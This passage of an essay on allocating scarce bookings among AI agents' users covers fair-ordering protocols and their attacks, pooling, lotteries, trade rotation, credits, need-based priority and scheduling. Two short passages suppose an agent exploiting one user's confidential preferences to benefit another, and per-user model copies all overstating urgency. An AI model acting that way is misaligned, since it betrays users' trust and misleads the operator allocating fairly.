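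Cycles can occur only when delays are long compared with the gaps between requests. Server 3 can receive Chloe's request before Ana's only if Ana's takes at least five seconds longer to reach it. Kelkar and colleagues show that the paradox disappears if every request reaches all the servers at almost the same time.

Another way to avoid cycles is to have each server record when each request arrives and then order the requests by their median times, since numbers always form a single sequence. Kelkar and colleagues show how one dishonest server can manipulate this method. Suppose five servers receive Ana's request at seconds 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2, and Ben's at seconds 2, 2, 5, 5 and 3. Every server received Ana's first, and the medians are 2 for Ana and 3 for Ben. If the fifth server swaps its two times, the medians become 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so Ben is served first.

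### Grouping requests that form a cycle

Aequitas deals with cycles by relaxing the rule. If enough servers received Ana's request before Ben's, hers must not come later than his, but the two may come at the same time. The servers first exchange their records and agree on which ones to use. They then link each request to any that should follow it, and put requests whose links form a loop into one group. They output the groups in order, and the original rule still holds between requests in different groups.

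Later researchers call this batch-order fairness. These groups contain requests whose order can't be determined from the servers' records, whereas a batch normally contains requests that arrive within a stated window. The requests inside each group still need to be ranked. One simple method in Aequitas is alphabetical order, which would always put Ana first if an operator applied it to users' names. An operator could also pool the group's requests.

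A lower threshold γ requires more servers. When network delays have a known limit, Aequitas needs more than 2*f*/(2γ − 1) servers to cope with *f* dishonest ones. With one dishonest server, that means at least three servers if γ is 1 and at least five if γ is three quarters.

A lower threshold doesn't always make the system fairer, even though it counts more pairs, as Ramseyer and Goel (2023) show in *Fair Ordering in Replicated Systems via Streaming Social Choice*. Suppose there is a fourth user, Dev, and three servers record the orders Ana-Ben-Chloe-Dev, Chloe-Dev-Ana-Ben and Dev-Ana-Ben-Chloe. All three have Ana before Ben, but two have Ben before Chloe, two have Chloe before Dev, and two have Dev before Ana. At a threshold of two thirds, all four requests form a loop and are put in one group, where Ben may end up ahead of Ana. At a threshold of 1, only the unanimous pair counts, so Ana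 must not come after Ben. In other cases the lower threshold does better, because it protects a pair on which only two of the three servers agree.

Ramseyer and Goel make a more basic criticism. A system could put every request it ever receives into one group, arrange them in any order, and still satisfy the definition, though Aequitas doesn't do this. They require groups to be as small as possible, allowing for some dishonest reports. A system may reverse a pair only if a chain of other pairs, with nearly as much support, points the other way. Their method, called Ranked Pairs, starts with the pairs on which most servers agree and skips any pair that would complete a loop. In the example with Dev, it first places Ana before Ben, then overrides one of the weaker majorities.

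Large groups also cause delays. Aequitas releases nothing from a group until it has seen the whole group, and new requests can keep extending it. *Themis* (2023), a successor to Aequitas, fixes this by releasing requests and settling some of their order later. It needs at least 4*f* + 1 servers to cope with *f* dishonest ones, or five servers if one is dishonest. Adoption was slow. Xue and Kannan wrote in *Travelers* (2024) that they knew of no well-known project that ran a fair-ordering protocol, although Chainlink had promised one more than three years earlier.

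### Deliberate cycles and fast followers

Natural cycles are uncommon, but an outsider can create them on purpose. Vafadar and Khabbazian (2023), in *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering*, need only two ordinary requests to do it. Call them X and Y. The attacker sends X and then Y to the first third of the servers, and only Y to the second third. After a pause, in which Ana, Ben and Chloe send their requests, the attacker sends X to the second third, and X and then Y to the last third. The servers now have these records:

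- First third: X, Y, Ana, Ben, Chloe
- Second third: Y, Ana, Ben, Chloe, X
- Last third: Ana, Ben, Chloe, X, Y

Every server is honest and received the requests from Ana, Ben and Chloe in the right order. But two thirds of the servers have X before Y, two thirds have Y before Ana, and two thirds have Chloe before X. The loop now runs through all five requests, so they fall into one group and batch-order fairness no longer protects Ana's place. The attack can affect requests that are much further apart than the network delay. Ranked Pairs would withstand this version because it fixes the unanimous order of the three users' requests before it considers X and Y.

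In *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems*, published in September 2026, He, Qiu and colleagues limit the damage in another way. Their system, *FlashOrder*, uses the servers' reports to give each request a position on a line. It then clusters requests that lie close together and sorts the clusters before sorting within them, so that a cycle doesn't draw in the requests around it. In a simulated attack, the worst-affected request moved 34 places, compared with 301 under Themis. With 101 servers, *FlashOrder* confirmed transactions in 180 milliseconds and Themis in 779. This makes fair ordering much more practical, though a true cycle still forces the system to go against some majority.

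A more serious problem, which came to light in November, is that a request can get ahead of the one that prompted it (Feng, Wu and Liu, 2026, *Causal Overtaking in Fair Transaction Ordering*). Suppose a reseller controls one server and sees Ana's request there. The reseller alerts accomplices in several cities, who all send the same competing request to the servers nearest them. Each server keeps only the first copy that reaches it. Ana's request has to reach every server from one place, so most servers may receive the reseller's first and honestly report that order.

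Feng and colleagues simulated the attack on Themis with 101 servers, using measured internet delays. The follower went first in 79.1 per cent of cases with one set of measurements and 89.8 per cent with another. They also prove that no rule based only on the order of receipt can always prevent the attack. The reseller might have decided to buy before Ana did and sent exactly the same copies. The reseller would then deserve to go first, but the servers' records would be the same in both cases. The researchers' partial remedy is to combine the reports of nearby servers into one per region. In tests with 21 servers, this roughly halved the success rate of their standard attack and reversed fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary pairs on which all honest servers agreed.

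### When one clock is enough

Most operators of AI agents can avoid these difficulties. Blockchains use many servers because their users don't want to trust any one party with the order. Ana, Ben and Chloe already trust one operator to act for them, so that operator can send all their requests through a single entry point that numbers them as they arrive, which produces a single order without cycles.

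Only requests that compete for the same thing need ranking, so an operator can avoid putting millions of users in a single queue, which might be slow. Rashnu, one of the systems that He and colleagues compared with their own, ranks only transactions that affect the same data. An operator could likewise keep a separate queue for each hotel and each clinic, and answer a request for a train timetable without queuing it. This is harder when Ana asks for "any central hotel", because her request belongs in several queues and the operator needs a shared clock for them.

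Order fairness becomes relevant when no single component receives every request first. An operator may have data centres on different continents, each able to make bookings, or run many sub-agents that take instructions from different users and share what they learn. Several companies might also want a common queue that none of them controls. In the first two cases, the operator can still choose one clock to decide the order, though this causes a short delay for users far from it. It should choose the clock in advance, because otherwise, with the three conflicting records in the first cycle, it could put Ana, Ben or Chloe first and justify the choice with a genuine server log.

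Keeping everything inside one company also makes followers easier to identify. Servers on a blockchain can't determine why somebody sent a request, but an operator can log which sub-agent read Ana's request and when. If another sub-agent then makes a competing purchase, the operator can check the log to see whether information about hers could have reached it.

Whoever runs a single clock can cheat. Feng and colleagues note that a lone sequencer, the component that sets the order, can place its own transactions around those of its users. Time priority therefore still needs the rule that the operator goes last, and some protection against altered records. It also needs a tie-break, because even a clock that is run honestly has limited precision. If Ana's and Ben's requests get the same timestamp, order of arrival can't settle whose goes first.

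## The view that rival requests are equal and should be pooled, drawn by lot or taken in turn

On the equal-claims view, requests can tie even when their timestamps differ. If Ana asks for a room one second before Ben and five seconds before Chloe, the agent can't tell from that who needs a room most or who has put up with a long wait. Ana may just have a faster phone. An operator should therefore batch the requests that arrive within a stated window and treat them as simultaneous. Everyone in the batch then has an equal claim, and the agent can share the burden among them, draw lots or have them take turns.

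Small differences in arrival time still matter at the edge of a window. If each window lasts five seconds and the first closes just before 9:00:05, Chloe misses it. Ana and Ben get the two cheapest rooms at 110 dollars each, and Chloe pays 150. But small differences matter less often than under time priority, where a one-second lead always counts. With ten-second windows whose edges the users can't predict, a one-second lead puts two people in different batches one time in ten.

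A critic could also object that if five seconds carry no weight, perhaps the next five don't either, and so on until a month on a waiting list counts for nothing. Supporters can avoid that conclusion by serving the batches in order, so that a long wait still earns priority. Their view then differs from time priority only for short gaps, and the operator has to decide which gaps count as short.

### Sharing the price of the rooms

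At the hotel, the agent buys the rooms for 100, 120 and 150 dollars and charges each user the average, 123.33. Ana pays 23.33 more than she would if the rooms were assigned in order of arrival, Ben pays 3.33 more and Chloe pays 26.67 less. The agent needs to move money between them, so it could book all three rooms in the operator's name and bill the users equally, or let each user pay the hotel and then settle the differences.

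If the agent drew lots for the order, each user would be equally likely to pay 100, 120 or 150 dollars, so the average price would be the same for everyone. With pooling, each user pays that average for certain, which is the main advantage of pooling wherever the agent can divide the gain or loss.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a related design for stock markets, the frequent batch auction. An exchange divides the day into short intervals, perhaps a tenth of a second each, and keeps new orders hidden until the interval ends. It then finds the price at which supply meets demand, and all trades happen at that price. If there are too few shares for the buyers who bid exactly that price, orders left over from earlier intervals go first, but arriving early within an interval gives an order no priority.

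This uniform price differs from the average that the agent charges. If four owners offered the rooms separately in such an auction and each user bid up to 185 dollars, the price would have to be at least 150, or the owner of the third room wouldn't sell. The users would together pay at least 450 dollars instead of 370, and the extra money would go to the owners of the two cheaper rooms. When an agent buys at posted prices and averages the bill, its users keep that money.

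An exchange can also stop everyone from trading until the interval ends, which the agent cannot do. If the agent waits five seconds to see who else asks and a stranger takes the 100-dollar room meanwhile, the users pay 120, 150 and 190 dollars, or 153.33 each on average, which is as bad for them as letting the operator buy first. The agent can avoid this risk by booking each room as soon as a request arrives and averaging the bills when the window closes. Batching then changes only how much each user pays and doesn't delay any booking.

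Pooling is harder when people have price limits. If Ben will pay no more than 110 dollars, the average of 123.33 is too high for him, so the agent leaves him out. Ana and Chloe then pay 110 each, a price he would have accepted. The agent could keep him by charging him 110 and the other two 130, but then anyone could get a discount by stating a low limit. A stricter rule that drops anyone who won't pay the average excludes Ben, but it gives nobody a reason to understate their limit.

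### What securities regulators require of a pool

Investment firms often combine clients' orders because one large order can be cheaper to carry out than many small ones that compete with each other. Article 68 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 68 Aggregation and allocation of orders* (2020), sets three conditions for this. Combining the orders must be unlikely to work "overall to the disadvantage of any client" involved. The firm must tell each client that combining orders may work against them on a particular order. The firm must also have a fair allocation policy that covers how the size and price of orders affect each client's share, and what happens if the market fills only part of the combined order.

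The word "overall" allows for Ana's loss of 23.33 dollars today, provided she can expect to gain on other days. But suppose Ana is always first because her software sends her requests the moment rooms go on sale. Then pooling costs her money every time. She is worse off than under time priority, but no worse off than if the agent had drawn lots every time. Article 68 gives no baseline for judging disadvantage, so it leaves open whether Ana was entitled to the benefit of her speed.

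The American standard for combining clients' orders comes from a September 1995 letter. In it, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, assured an adviser named SMC Capital that they would not recommend action against it for combining orders. SMC had promised to follow certain procedures, and Headspace's *Fool Me Once*, a 2024 compliance newsletter, traces the standards the SEC still applies back to them. National Law Review (2018) summarises the main ones. Before placing the order, the adviser writes down which clients are taking part and how much each should get. Every client pays the average share price and a proportionate part of the transaction costs. If the order is only partly filled, each client gets a share *pro rata*, meaning in proportion to the amount written down for them.

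Writing the division down first prevents cherry-picking, in which a manager waits to see how a trade turns out and then gives the good ones to favoured accounts. SMC's procedures allowed later changes for good cause. SEC (1995) staff explained in a letter that December that the adviser would have to give its reasons in writing and its compliance officer would have to approve them within an hour of the market's opening the next day. An operator of AI agents could follow the same procedure in milliseconds, recording the batch and the sharing rule before making any booking and logging a reason for every exception.

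Neither regulator requires a single formula. Article 68 leaves the details to the firm's policy, and the SEC staff noted that methods other than SMC's might also be lawful. American advisers don't have to pool orders at all, but according to the December letter, those who don't should generally tell their clients and explain the consequences, such as higher commissions. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, told the SEC (2017) that advisers who couldn't combine orders might have to send competing orders for the same security into the market, with worse results for clients overall. The staff agreed to let firms continue combining orders despite new European rules on how clients pay for research, and confirmed that the SMC letter still stood.

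The American approach is more lenient toward firms than the loyalty view. The SMC letter covers pools that include funds in which the adviser or its employees have a stake, as long as the procedures prevent any account from being systematically disadvantaged. If the hotel's operator joined the pool on those terms, all four parties would pay 140 dollars.

| | Order of arrival, operator last | Users pool, operator last | Operator joins the pool |
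|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 123.33 | 140 |
| Ben | 120 | 123.33 | 140 |
| Chloe | 150 | 123.33 | 140 |
| Operator | 190 | 190 | 140 |

Everyone in the last column gets the same price, but the three users pay 50 dollars more in total than they would without the operator in their pool. Ana, Ben and Chloe have equal claims because the agent owes each of them the same service. The operator has no such claim on its own agent, so equality among the users is not a reason to include the operator in their pool.

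### Padded requests and extra accounts

Pro rata sharing works badly when people can choose how much to ask for. Suppose Ana and Ben each need ten concert tickets, and only ten are left. If both ask for ten, each gets five. If Ben asks for 20 instead, his request makes up two thirds of the total, so he gets 6.67 tickets on average and Ana gets 3.33. Ana can restore the even split by also asking for 20, but then Ben has a reason to ask for 40.

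In a securities pool, padding an order is risky because a client whose order is filled completely has to pay for all of it. An agent could impose the same risk by making users commit to everything they request. That would deter Ben if there might be 40 tickets left, since he could end up with ten he doesn't want, but it wouldn't deter him if he knows there are only ten.

Another remedy is to share equally but give nobody more than they asked for. The agent raises everyone's share together, stops raising a user's share at the amount requested, and divides what remains equally among the others. If there are ten tickets, and Ana wants two while Ben and Chloe want ten each, Ana gets two and the others get four each. Ben would still get four if he asked for 20. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that this is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats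 people alike whatever their names, and never rewards a false request. The proof assumes that each person has an ideal amount and likes a share less the further it is from that amount.

People can also game the equal-shares rule by opening extra accounts. If Ben opens a second account, the ten tickets for him and Ana are split three ways, and his two accounts get 6.67 tickets, exactly what he got by padding his request under the pro rata rule. Pro rata sharing is immune to this trick because two requests for five count the same as one request for ten. An operator should therefore prefer equal shares if it can verify who its users are, and pro rata shares if it can't but can make people pay for everything they request.

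### Drawing lots for the appointment

If three users have equal claims to one clinic appointment, a lottery looks like the natural way to choose among them, since the appointment can't be divided. The agent might instead sell the slot to one user and pay the other two, but that would favour whoever has the most money.

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) gives the best-known argument for drawing lots. For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, not just a general reason to think an outcome would be good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If three people have equal claims to one appointment, this is possible only if nobody gets it. Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair, but thinks the waste would normally outweigh the fairness. A lottery is the next best option because an equal chance acts as a substitute for the appointment and so partly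 satisfies each person's claim.

A chance may not satisfy any part of a claim. If Ben loses the draw, he has no appointment, just as if the agent had simply picked Ana. Henning (2015), in *From Choice to Chance?*, examines the argument that a chance does partly satisfy a claim, along with two others, one about fair procedures and one about what people would ideally agree to. Henning rejects all three and concludes that nobody has a duty to hold a lottery when equal claims conflict, and that one may just pick somebody, even on a whim.

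That conclusion is more plausible for a single human choice than for an agent with millions of users. A person's whims vary from day to day, but copies of one model may consistently share a leaning. If the model slightly prefers confident requests, as Yang and colleagues feared, then "just picking" would favour the same kind of user in every clinic. Stone (2011) offers a better defence of lotteries for this case in *The Luck of the Draw*. When no good reasons remain for choosing one person over another, a lottery keeps bad reasons from affecting the choice. This argument holds even if having had a chance is worth nothing to the loser.

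Defenders of time priority can reply that arrival order is itself a lottery, so if luck decided that Ana asked five seconds before Chloe, the agent doesn't need to draw lots. *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?*, by the ethicist James Childress (1970), makes a similar point about scarce medical treatment, counting first come, first served as a natural form of chance. But arrival order is a fair lottery only if each user is equally likely to come first. Faster software or a nearby server gives some people better odds every time, and people can buy these advantages. Drawing lots among the requests in each batch removes the advantage within that batch.

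### When users want different things

A lottery can also cover several items at once. The agent draws a random order of users, and each user in turn gets the remaining option they ranked highest. Economists call this random serial dictatorship. No user gains by submitting a false list, because the list can't affect their place in the order and an honest list gets them the best option left.

The method can still waste opportunities. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) show how in *A New Solution to the Random Assignment Problem*, with an example that fits a clinic with four free slots. Ana and Ben would most like Monday, then Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Chloe and a fourth user, Dev, would most like Tuesday, then Monday, Thursday and Wednesday. If the agent draws a random order, each user has these chances:

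| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order for all four | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Two coin tosses | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second row, Ana and Ben toss a coin for Monday and the loser takes Wednesday, while Chloe and Dev toss for Tuesday and the loser takes Thursday. All four do better than under the random order. That order causes a loss when, for example, Ana and Ben come first and second, because Ben then takes Tuesday, which is Chloe and Dev's first choice. Bogomolnaia and Moulin propose a rule that avoids such losses, but under it a user can sometimes gain by submitting a false list. For an agent, honest lists are probably worth more than avoiding this small loss, since false lists would undermine any rule that relies on them.

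### Extra tickets in the draw

A lottery is unfair if one person can enter more than once. If Ben enters the draw for the appointment from two accounts, his chance rises from a third to a half, and Ana's and Chloe's fall to a quarter each. With five accounts, his chance is five in seven. The clinic can limit repeat entries because it needs the patient's name, which lets the agent count all requests for one patient as a single entry. Repeat entries are harder to prevent for a hotel room or restaurant table, because Ben can ask a friend to book for him without either of them lying.

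Free entry to a lottery also attracts people who hardly care about winning. If ten users who might find an appointment handy join the three who really want one, each person's chance falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 13. A queue discourages such users by making them wait. The agent could discourage them by requiring payment approved in advance or charging a fee for not turning up, though fees are harder on poorer users.

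Timing is a problem here too. When Ana asks at 9:00:00, the agent doesn't know whether anyone else will. If it waits for the window to close, a patient who phones the clinic may take the slot. The agent could book at once in Ana's name and move the booking if Ben or Chloe wins the draw, but only if the clinic allows that. If the clinic doesn't, the window should be very short, and there may be no time for a lottery for a slot that might be taken in seconds.

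### Taking turns

A lottery is fair before the draw, but the same person can lose repeatedly. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same appointment on 100 occasions and the agent tosses a fair coin each time. The gap between their total wins has a standard deviation of 10, and there is about a 3.5 per cent chance that one of them wins more than 60 times. If they take turns instead, the gap is never more than one.

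When investment advisers can't pool their clients' trades, they use turns, a practice called trade rotation. An adviser's clients may hold their accounts with several platforms, each of which expects to handle its own customers' trades. When the adviser buys a stock for all its clients, it sends the order to one platform after another. If the same platform always went first, its customers would always trade before the adviser's other purchases had moved the price. According to CAPIS's *The Elephant in the Room*, advisers rotate the sequence to try to treat the platforms fairly.

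Baird's *Important Information about Investment Managers’ Trade Rotation Policies* (2021) warns the brokerage firm's clients that those whose trades come near the end of a rotation bear the price effect of the earlier trades and may get a worse price. This would even out if every client took a turn at the end. But Baird listed 46 investment managers, including its own asset management arm, whose policies let them finish trading for the accounts they run directly before they send updates to the model portfolios that others copy. Clients who follow those models trade last "on a regular and consistent basis". Baird did not monitor whether the managers followed their policies or whether the results were fair.

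A firm can have a rotation policy and still always put one group last. It can also leave clients out of the rotation by accident. LPL Financial warns in its *Model Wealth Portfolios Program Brochure* (2026) that customers who take its tax service may not be part of its standard rotation. An AI operator might likewise leave out users who need an extra check on each payment, without meaning them any harm. Its rule should state who is in the rotation and how the rotation works.

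The sharpest criticism of trade rotation comes from CAPIS, a trading firm that sells an alternative. In *Trade Rotation*, Halverson (2025) argues that the practice creates at best a perception of fairness. The paper promotes a CAPIS product that combines the accounts into one block at one average price. In *Unfair in Any Market*, Viani and Halverson add that clients' results are still unequal when luck decides who does worse. Their main example is Apple, whose share price ranged from $196.00 to $213.50 on 5 August 2024. Some of an adviser's clients could have paid as much as $15 more per share than others because they traded later in the day.

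The example is weaker than it looks because markets worldwide were in turmoil that day, and most of the price movement had nothing to do with the order in which any adviser traded. On another day the price could fall, and the late clients would do better. Differences of that kind tend to even out over many trades. The price effect that Baird describes is a lasting disadvantage because it always affects whoever trades later, but a proper rotation spreads it among the clients. Viani and Halverson have a stronger argument about a client who trades only a few times, since neither effect has time to even out.

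Pooling, which they prefer, can also cost clients money. CAPIS's *Why Does Trade Rotation Still Persist?* reports that some platforms charge from $3 to more than $25 per account whenever an adviser trades outside the platform. For a client buying 20 shares, a $25 fee adds $1.25 per share, which could easily exceed the harm from going last. Bond trades may not carry this added cost. Schwab (2026) lists trades that managers placed outside Schwab's platform in 2025. Most of the bond strategies listed did all their trading elsewhere, and many reported no added cost, though Schwab didn't verify the figures. One of the managers, GW&K, argued that it gets better prices by combining its clients' orders into large blocks.

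Most AI operators face no such fees, because all their users' requests already pass through one system. They can average the hotel price across users, so they have little reason to make them take turns. Turns make more sense for appointments, tables and other things the agent can't divide.

### Picking in a fair sequence

Simple alternation favours whoever goes first. Suppose four appointments are worth 8, 7, 6 and 5 points to both Ana and Ben, and each in turn takes the best one left. If Ana goes first, she gets 14 points and Ben gets 12.

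| Appointment worth | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ben | 14 | 12 |
| Balanced alternation | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ana | 13 | 13 |

Suppose Ana and Ben take turns choosing from eight prizes worth 8 points down to 1. Under strict alternation, Ana picks first in every pair of turns and gains a point on Ben each time, so she finishes with 20 points and he finishes with 16. Balanced alternation, which Brams and Taylor (1999) recommend in *The Win-Win Solution*, makes up for this by reversing the order in the second pair. The next four turns go to Ben, Ana, Ana and Ben, and each user finishes with 18 points.

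No order of turns can make up for one appointment that is worth far more than the rest. If the appointments are worth 10, 2, 2 and 1, Ana, who picks first, gets 11 and Ben gets 4 even under balanced alternation. Tossing a coin for the first turn would be fairer, and letting Ben have all three of the other appointments would be fairer still, since Ana would then get 10 and Ben 5.

When people who take turns have different preferences, one of them can gain by picking strategically. Suppose Ana values four slots, W, X, Y and Z, at 8, 7, 2 and 1 points, while Ben values them at 1, 8, 7 and 2. If both pick honestly in strict alternation, Ana takes W, Ben X, Ana Y and Ben Z, and each gets 10 points. But if Ana knows that Ben doesn't want W, she can take X first. Ben then takes Y, Ana takes W and Ben is left with Z, which gives Ana 15 points and Ben 9.

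People who pick for themselves may have to guess at each other's tastes. An agent acting for both Ana and Ben doesn't have to guess, so it could use what Ben told it in confidence to pick strategically for Ana. A rule for taking turns should therefore require the agent to pick honestly from each user's own list, without looking at anyone else's.

### Envy when the prizes keep coming

Picking sequences assume that everyone can see all the prizes in advance. An agent usually gets requests for one thing at a time and has to give each thing out before it knows what comes next, which makes alternation risky. Suppose good and useless appointments alternate, and Ana's turn always falls on a good one. After 100 appointments, each person has had 50 turns, but Ana has 50 good appointments and Ben has none. If the agent had tossed a coin each time, the typical gap would have been about seven good appointments.

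Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018) study this problem in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*. Items arrive one by one, and each of *n* people values each item somewhere between 0 and 1. The agent must give each item to someone immediately and can't take it back. A person's *envy* towards another is the value they place on the other's items minus the value they place on their own. The researchers assume the worst case, in which an opponent who has seen all the earlier decisions chooses how much each person values the next item.

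Even then, giving each item to a random person keeps the largest envy after *T* items to around √(*T*/*n*), apart from constants and slowly growing factors. Total envy still rises, but envy per item shrinks towards zero. With two people, √(*T*/*n*) is about 7 after 100 items and about 71 after 10,000, so the average per item falls from 0.07 to 0.007. Benadè and colleagues also give a non-random method that achieves the same kind of bound by tracking who has received what. They prove that no method can do substantially better against such an opponent.

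Their result supports lotteries where the prizes are unpredictable and the same people compete many times. Alternation remains better for prizes that are nearly alike, such as weekly appointments of the same length. The guarantee means little to a user who meets a rival only twice. It also allows waste, because a random draw may give an item to someone who barely wants it. Zeng and Psomas (2020) show in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* that this waste is hard to avoid in the worst case. No method that makes envy per item shrink to zero can guarantee that everyone does at least as well as under random allocation and someone does better. They also found that the conflict largely disappears if the values come from a known distribution and one item's value doesn't depend on earlier ones. An operator with good records of past demand may be closer to this easier case.

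### Credit for losing

Turns are hard to define when the rivals keep changing. Ana may compete with Ben on Monday, with Chloe on Wednesday and with strangers after that. A credit scheme solves this by giving each user a running balance instead of a place in a rotation. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe enter a draw for an appointment with one ticket each, and Ana wins. Ben and Chloe then each get a second ticket for their next draw. If the same three enter that draw, Ana has one chance in five of winning and the others have two in five each.

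Several American states have long used such schemes for hunting licences. Nevada gives unsuccessful applicants bonus points and squares them to set the number of extra entries in the next draw, so someone with three points gets nine extra entries. Colorado has traditionally given many licences to the applicants with the most preference points, which makes the process more like a queue. Newcomers always have some chance if points only add entries, but they may wait years if the applicants with the most points go first.

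A credit can also record how much someone lost. At the hotel, the agent might charge the posted prices in order of arrival and note that Ana paid 23.33 dollars less than the average, Ben 3.33 less and Chloe 26.67 more. The next time they want the same kind of room, Chloe goes first. This spreads the cost much as pooling does, without transferring any money, but it works only if Chloe comes back.

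Some schemes let users decide when to spend their credit. *A Self-Contained Karma Economy for the Dynamic Allocation of Common Resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which users bid with points called karma. They can't buy karma, and the points that winners spend go to the other users. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes a similar system that Feeding America, a network of food banks, has run since 2005. The network used to offer each load of donated food to the food bank next in line, whether or not it needed that food. Now food banks bid for loads with an internal currency, and the network redistributes what they spend among them. A food bank can save for the loads it most wants, which neither a lottery nor a rotation allows.

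Giving credit to people who lose a draw encourages them to enter draws they hope to lose. Ben could request every restaurant table in town, hope to miss most of them, and use the extra tickets he earns to improve his chances at the one he wants. The operator can reduce this by giving credit only for requests with payment approved in advance, and by taking the credit away from anyone who wins and then declines. It should also keep separate balances for different kinds of request, so that no one can use credit from missed restaurant tables to get a doctor's appointment ahead of a sick person.

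Even with separate balances, a credit helps only a person who can wait. If Chloe is seriously ill and loses today's draw for the clinic, a better chance next month may come too late.

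## The view that the order should follow need, efficiency, rank or payment

A lottery or a rota can leave a seriously ill person waiting, so some people think certain requests should go first no matter when they arrive. They disagree about whether priority should depend on how much a user needs what they asked for, how much work the agent can get done, the user's rank, or what the user pays.

Suppose the clinic's last appointment today is for travel vaccinations. Ana asked first and flies next week, Ben flies in a month, and Chloe flies tonight. Ana and Ben can come another day and still be ready in time, so an agent that decides by need gives the appointment to Chloe. Under time priority, Ana would get it, though she gains almost nothing from having it today.

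### Need and triage

The need that matters here is how much a user would lose by going later, which can differ from how badly off they are. Ben may have the weakest health of the three, but an appointment next week would protect him just as well.

Needing something also differs from wanting it badly. Scanlon argued in *Preference and urgency* (1975) that ranking people's claims by their own preferences conflicts with our intuitions about urgency. A man might go hungry to build a monument to his god, but strangers have less reason to help him build it than to help somebody eat. Scanlon found the reasons for using an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. An agent would still need such a standard, because otherwise the users with the strongest feelings would always go first.

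Doctors have long sorted patients by urgency, a practice called triage. Staff at the British general practices studied in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* argued that unchecked demand would overwhelm them and urgent problems and vulnerable patients would be missed among the requests. An operator with millions of users could have the same problem.

Patients disagree about whether need should set the order. In the interviews for *Inclusion health patient perspectives on remote access to general practice*, several people thought triage helped doctors to prioritise, and one wanted the most vulnerable to go first. Three thought everyone should wait the same time, because people with emergencies shouldn't be going to a general practice at all. Their objection is that needs there are too similar to rank. The needs people bring to an AI agent are often that similar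 too. At the hotel, for example, going last costs a user at most 50 dollars.

### Users who exaggerate

When the order follows need, people have a reason to overstate theirs. Some patients in *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* had learnt that complaining of chest pain or collapse would move them out of the lowest triage category. Doctors would notice that the complaint didn't match the patient's condition, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. Honest patients in the lowest category often waited many hours. British patients who request appointments online have also learnt which words get a response, according to *Choreographing Triage*. One filled every field of the form with "I NEED TO SEE SOMEONE".

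Those who act for a patient can also press for a higher place in the order. Since October 2018, the United States has ranked adults waiting for a donor heart in six levels of urgency. A transplant centre can request an exception if it thinks a patient is as ill as those who meet the criteria for a higher level. The system was meant to make exceptions rarer, partly by adding the most common reasons for them to the standard criteria (*Bridging Over Troubled Waters*). Instead, exceptions rose to about 30 to 40 per cent of listings. Reviewers approve more than 95 per cent of requests, although patients with exceptions are less likely to die while waiting than those who met the standard criteria (*High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*).

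This doesn't prove that the centres exaggerate. In *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) note that studies comparing the risks at the top two levels have reached different results. But a doctor who argues for one patient has little reason to consider the others. If an operator runs a separate copy of its model for each user and tells each copy to do its best for that user, the copies may all describe their requests as urgent.

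An operator that holds all three requests can do better by asking everyone the same factual question, such as when they fly, and checking the answer against a ticket. But Ana and Ben must then also reveal their travel plans or lose their chance of priority. If a claim can't be checked, the operator could let each user mark only a few requests a year as urgent. A false claim would then use up an urgent request that the user might need later, though a fixed allowance disadvantages people who are often ill.

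### Shortest job first

Efficiency is another reason to depart from the order of arrival. Suppose the agent can work on one job at a time, and Ana's takes 6 minutes, Ben's 1 and Chloe's 2. In that order, the jobs finish after 6, 7 and 9 minutes, an average of 7.33. If the agent works from shortest to longest, they finish after 1, 3 and 9 minutes, an average of 4.33.

Taking the shortest jobs first gives the lowest average wait. Whenever a longer job comes directly before a shorter one, swapping them saves the owner of the shorter job more time than the owner of the longer one loses. Swapping Ana's job with Ben's brings his forward by 6 minutes and delays hers by 1.

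This improvement means that Ana finishes after 9 minutes instead of 6. She could also wait indefinitely if other users keep sending short jobs, which engineers call starvation. An agent could avoid this by working on all the jobs at once and giving each an equal share of its capacity. But Ana would still finish after 9 minutes, and the average would be worse than with shortest first.

| | Order of arrival | Shortest first | Equal sharing |
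|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (6 minutes) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben (1 minute) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Chloe (2 minutes) | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Average finish | 7.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

### Justitia and Duru

Companies that run AI agents face this choice whenever several tasks compete for the same chips. In *Justitia*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) order tasks by when each would finish under equal sharing, but give the first task all the capacity it can use. In the example, Ben would finish first under equal sharing, then Chloe, then Ana. Served in that order, they finish after 1, 3 and 9 minutes, so the average finishing time is as low as when the shortest task goes first, and nobody finishes later than under equal sharing.

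Justitia differs from shortest first when new jobs keep arriving. It gives each task a fixed number on arrival, equal to the task's length plus the service that equal sharing would by then have given to a task present from the start. Ana's number is 6. Once that service passes 5 minutes, a new one-minute job gets a number above 6 and has to go after hers. The researchers prove that no task finishes more than a fixed time later than it would under ideal equal sharing.

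Justitia has to predict how much work a task will need. It measures work by how much memory the task occupies and for how long, because memory usually runs out first. By this measure, a model call with *p* tokens (pieces of words) of input and *d* tokens of output takes *pd* + *d*²/2 units of work, so the work rises steeply with the length of the answer. The predictions were off by 53 per cent on average, but when the researchers multiplied or divided the true amounts of work by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5 per cent.

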